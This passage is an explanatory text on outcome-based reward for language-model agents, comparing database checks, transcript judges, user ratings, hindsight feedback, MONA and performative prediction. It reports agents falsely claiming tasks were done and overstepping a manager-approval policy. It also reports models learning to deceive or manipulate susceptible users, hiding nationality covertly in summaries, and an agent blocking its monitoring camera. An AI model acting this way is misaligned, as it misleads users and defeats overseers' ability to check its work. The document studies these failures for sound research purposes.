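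The skills a model learns from the game seem to depend on what the players write. The model trained on summaries won 59.1% of creative writing comparisons with the untrained model, and the model trained on stories also improved slightly at summaries. The model trained on mathematics won only 40.9% of the creative writing comparisons, so playing the game with mathematics problems made its stories worse.

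## Scoring what a response brings about

In the writing game, the environment picks the spy before anyone writes, but the response helps to produce many other outcomes that people care about. For example, an agent may change a hotel booking, advice may lead someone to buy a television, or a published forecast may start a run on a bank. Rewarding such events is outcome grading, but the outcomes are not causally independent of the response. How much this matters depends on what the model can change to earn the reward.

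### Agents graded by the records they leave

In October 2026, Microsoft published ThinkingBox, a test environment for customer-service agents, on Hugging Face. These agents are language models that act by calling software tools. ThinkingBox grades them on the records they leave behind rather than the sentences they write (Kundu, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, 2026).

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A judge reading only the agent's final message might pass this run. ThinkingBox fails it because the booking doesn't match the record a correct run would leave.

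Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe 507 such tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. Each has a starting database, a company policy, a list of tools and a simulated user who reveals some details only when asked. When the conversation ends, each of m checks returns 1 or 0, and the reward is their product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

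A single wrong, missing or unwanted change makes the reward zero. The agent can use the tools in any order, as long as the final records are correct.

The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B on this reward for 50 steps of GRPO. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the October post about the training, reports that they used 187 separate tasks that the untrained model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. GRPO can learn only from such mixed results. The table shows results from 20 attempts at each of the 507 test tasks.

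| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 51.7% | 38 | 453 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 60.8% | 107 | 446 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.2% | 241 | – |

Training almost tripled the number of tasks that the model passed every time, but slightly reduced the number it passed at least once. It seems to have improved the model's consistency on tasks it could already solve more than its ability to solve new ones. The trained model overtook GPT-6 Astra in average success rate but was still much less consistent.

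The gains ranged from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in the bank's staff support. It is unclear how far they would extend to other kinds of work. Microsoft hasn't released the training tasks, and PyTorchKR points out that the October post and the code's documentation contradict each other on whether those tasks came from the same business areas as the test.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a test task in which a traveller wants to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the untrained model changed the room anyway, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. The trained model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts. A reward based on the traveller's satisfaction would probably have favoured the untrained model.

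The agent is scored on database records that it must change to do the task. The reward stays trustworthy because the agent can't change the expected records, which developers specify before the run. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the database, and the agent can alter records only through the listed tools. OpenEnv, a framework for training environments, documents a version in which the agent can't access the checks.

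Only 30 of the 507 tasks also test what the agent tells the user in its final response. In the other 477, an agent that leaves the right records but misstates the size of a refund still earns 1.

### Judges that credit the agent's account

Checking the outcome in a live business can be slow or harmful, since it may mean issuing a real refund just to grade an agent. Developers often have a judge read the transcript instead. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested how often such a judge passes failed runs.

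Quinn and colleagues' main test set had 62 runs of airline and retail tasks, of which 10 had succeeded and 52 had failed according to a database check. Qwen2.5-7B was both the agent and the judge. The judge could see the agent's messages, its tool calls and the results they returned, but not the final database. Quinn and colleagues started with a generic rubric and had a model revise it repeatedly, using other runs with known outcomes. They also tried adding four labelled examples to the generic rubric.

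| Judge's instructions | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed | Share of passed runs that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 2 of 10 | 9 of 52 | 82% |
| Generic rubric with four examples | 3 of 10 | 17 of 52 | 85% |
| Revised rubric | 2 of 10 | 6 of 52 | 75% |

The revised rubric passed six failed runs, down from nine. That is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half, and a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance.

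Those three runs do show what misled the judge. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. With the generic rubric, the judge passed the run even though the error was in the transcript. In another, the agent listed savings from downgrades it had never made.

Nobody trained a model on these verdicts. If someone did, most of the positive rewards would go to failed runs, and GRPO would make confident reports of success more common whether or not the agent had done the work. A stronger judge would probably catch an error message in plain view, but it would still have to infer the final state from the conversation, while a database check reads it directly.

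### Training on users' ratings

A popular model receives many ratings from its users, which makes them a convenient reward, but users can be misled too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In a travel-booking task, the model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the system had returned an error. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who responded well to this.

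These ratings may have accurately reflected how the users felt, but the model could raise them by changing those feelings instead of helping the users.

The model learned to manipulate susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of all users. It identified them from clues in the conversation and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The other users' ratings couldn't correct this, because the model could learn to treat the two groups differently. A developer who tested it on typical users would have missed the manipulation.

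Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety examples into training and having a judge filter out bad responses. Both helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

A milder version of the problem later appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward may have weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

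### Asking after the consequences

A rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the model has just influenced that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects feedback later, after the evaluator has seen the results of the advice. Letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be slow and unethical, so *RLHS* simulates those consequences.

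In Liang and colleagues' main setting, a chatbot advises a customer on three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' prices and eight other features, but the customer can't. Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer, makes the purchase, simulates how it turns out and then compares two conversations. The team collected 10,000 such comparisons and used them to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as chatbots.

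They also measured how well the customer actually did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks what the customer needs scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has one for $1,000 and another for $1,250, the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one scores 0.8.

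When Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their actual score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. When the model trained on feedback given after the simulated purchase, satisfaction and the actual score both rose, and the actual score ended above zero. Asked about the same products, this version of the chatbot said that none had 8K resolution.

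Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses. Their method also improved satisfaction and outcomes in a study with human participants. When trained this way only on shopping conversations, the model also did better on general tests of truthfulness, while training on immediate feedback lowered its scores.

The argument for the method rests on whose beliefs determine the expected score. Write U for the customer's score and s for the facts about the product:

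immediate feedback ≈ E[U], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight feedback ≈ E[U], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs

Suppose the chatbot persuades a customer that a 4K television is probably 8K. If the customer is 90% sure of this and thinks the price is the lowest available, they expect a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A simulator given the true resolution returns −1. The chatbot can raise the customer's expected score by lying, but not the simulator's score, because the simulator does not receive the conversation as input.

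Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, since the chatbot can't influence the simulator's mistakes. But the chatbot can still benefit from them. If the simulator overrates the battery life of one brand of laptop, the chatbot can learn to recommend that brand, much as a forecaster can learn to predict a resolver's regular mistakes.

The theory also treats the customer's preferences as fixed. In practice, a chatbot might persuade people that they never needed 8K, and they would then be satisfied even after the purchase. Harm that appears only after the simulated period wouldn't count either.

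### Approval before the consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead recommend having an overseer judge each action by its expected usefulness, before anyone knows the result. They call this method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so an early action that makes later rewards easier to get becomes more likely. MONA gives an action only its own immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Write rₜ for the reward at step t and aₜ for the approval. If both methods receive the same signals, step t is worth

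ordinary: (rₜ + aₜ) + (rₜ₊₁ + aₜ₊₁) + … up to the last step

MONA: rₜ + aₜ

For example, a model might write tests for a program and then code that has to pass them. Suppose the overseer gives trivial tests an approval of 0.4 and thorough ones 0.7, and the code later earns 1.0 on the trivial tests and 0.5 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the later reward to the approval, so the test-writing step gets 1.4 for trivial tests and 1.2 for thorough ones, and the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA counts only the approval for that step, so the model learns to write thorough tests. The overseer only has to judge which tests look better and doesn't need to know that the model could exploit easy ones.

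Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment like this one and two others. In the second, a model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. The reward was biased by nationality, and ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality covertly in the summary. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. MONA prevented such behaviour in all three experiments without giving the model any information that ordinary training lacked.

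A MONA agent can't learn a plan whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. Suppose checking old support tickets before changing a booking prevents errors ten steps later. An agent trained the ordinary way on ThinkingBox could learn this from the final records, but a MONA agent would learn it only if the overseer already thought the check worthwhile. MONA agents may therefore get less reward than ordinary ones even when the extra reward is legitimate.

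MONA also doesn't help when a single action misleads the overseer. An answer to an essay prompt is one action, so MONA reduces to an overseer grading the essay by trying to predict its effects. This grading is prone to all the usual errors of judges and rubrics.

Liang and colleagues distrust judgments made in advance because the shopping chatbot could deceive a customer who had no other source of information. An overseer with the product table, however, could have approved the honest chatbot before any purchase. Farquhar and colleagues distrust judgments based on results because an early action can influence a later reward, so in MONA the overseer judges the action without seeing that reward. Hindsight wouldn't help if the agent could alter the evidence, as the agent in the grid world did.

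### When the agent can influence its own goal

A database check and a user's rating both depend on what the model does, but only the rating can change what counts as success. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines this difference mathematically for agents that learn their goal while acting on it.

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a customer wants a refund, worth 4 points if granted, or a voucher, worth 10. If both are equally likely and the agent asks a neutral question and does what the customer says, it averages 7 points. Asking a leading question deducts 1 point but always produces the answer "voucher", so the agent scores 9. An agent that maximises its score will therefore ask the leading question.

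Yet giving the customer a voucher without asking would score one point higher, whether the true goal was a refund or a voucher, because it avoids the penalty for the leading question. The agent rejects this option because the goal would remain uncertain and its average score would be only 5, so it accepts the penalty in order to change how it will be scored.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Suppose ρ(R | h) is the probability the process assigns to goal R after a history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the average of ρ(R | h) over histories is the same for every policy the agent might follow.

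They also define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if it learns only about facts the agent's actions can't affect, such as what the customer wanted before the conversation. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines the goal, and the agent chooses whether heads means a refund or a voucher. Each goal has a 50% chance either way, so the agent can't rig the average, but its choice still affects the goal in each case.

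The expected records in ThinkingBox are uninfluenceable in this sense because developers specify them before the run. The ratings in Williams and colleagues' experiments correspond to a riggable process, since the model could change what earned a good rating. Hindsight feedback corrects for a customer's mistaken beliefs about a product, but only a standard set before the conversation prevents the model from raising its score by changing what the customer wants.

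### A forecast that makes itself true

A fixed standard can still reward the wrong kind of influence. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the events they predict. Suppose a fragile bank has a 40% chance of failing if a well-known forecaster puts that chance at zero. Each 10 percentage points added to the forecast scares off more depositors and raises the chance of failure by 5 points. The table gives the expected Brier score, where lower is better.

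| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the forecast of 80% matches the failure rate it brings about. A forecaster who published 40% and then kept updating to the observed rate would move to 60%, 70%, 75% and eventually 80%. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like this performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining converges to one if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and predictions have only a limited effect on events.

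But a forecast of 100%, not 80%, earns the best score, because it makes the bank's failure more likely and therefore easier to predict. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but the proof that it rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't change the event's probability. If a trainer scored each published forecast by the result it helped to cause, the model would learn to exaggerate the danger and bring down more banks.

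### Choosing between results and approval

Forecasts are safest to score against outcomes they can't affect, such as events that have already happened. Scoring a forecast of a future event is nearly as safe if nobody reads the forecast before the event. An overseer's approval is a poor substitute for the outcome, because the overseer usually knows no more about the future than the model does.

For agents that work entirely through recorded actions, checking the final state is usually safer than asking a judge or a customer, provided that the checks cover every change that matters and the agent can't alter the checks or the evidence they use. If the agent can tamper with the evidence, as in the grid world, a better check on the same evidence won't help, and approving each step is safer.

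Rating advice in hindsight is safer than rating it immediately when later facts settle whether the advice was good, as with a television's resolution or a course's entry requirements. Hindsight is less suitable for therapy or political discussion, where the response may change what the person wants and therefore how they judge it afterwards. An independent overseer who considers the likely effects is probably the better choice there, though the overseer can still make ordinary judging errors.

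Outcome grading can't penalise a bad action until its consequences have appeared. The delay matters little when an agent cancels a fictional booking in a simulator, but a dangerous medical recommendation may hurt a patient before it receives a low reward. A reliable simulation can supply the outcomes of such actions safely. Without one, someone has to judge the response before anyone acts on it.
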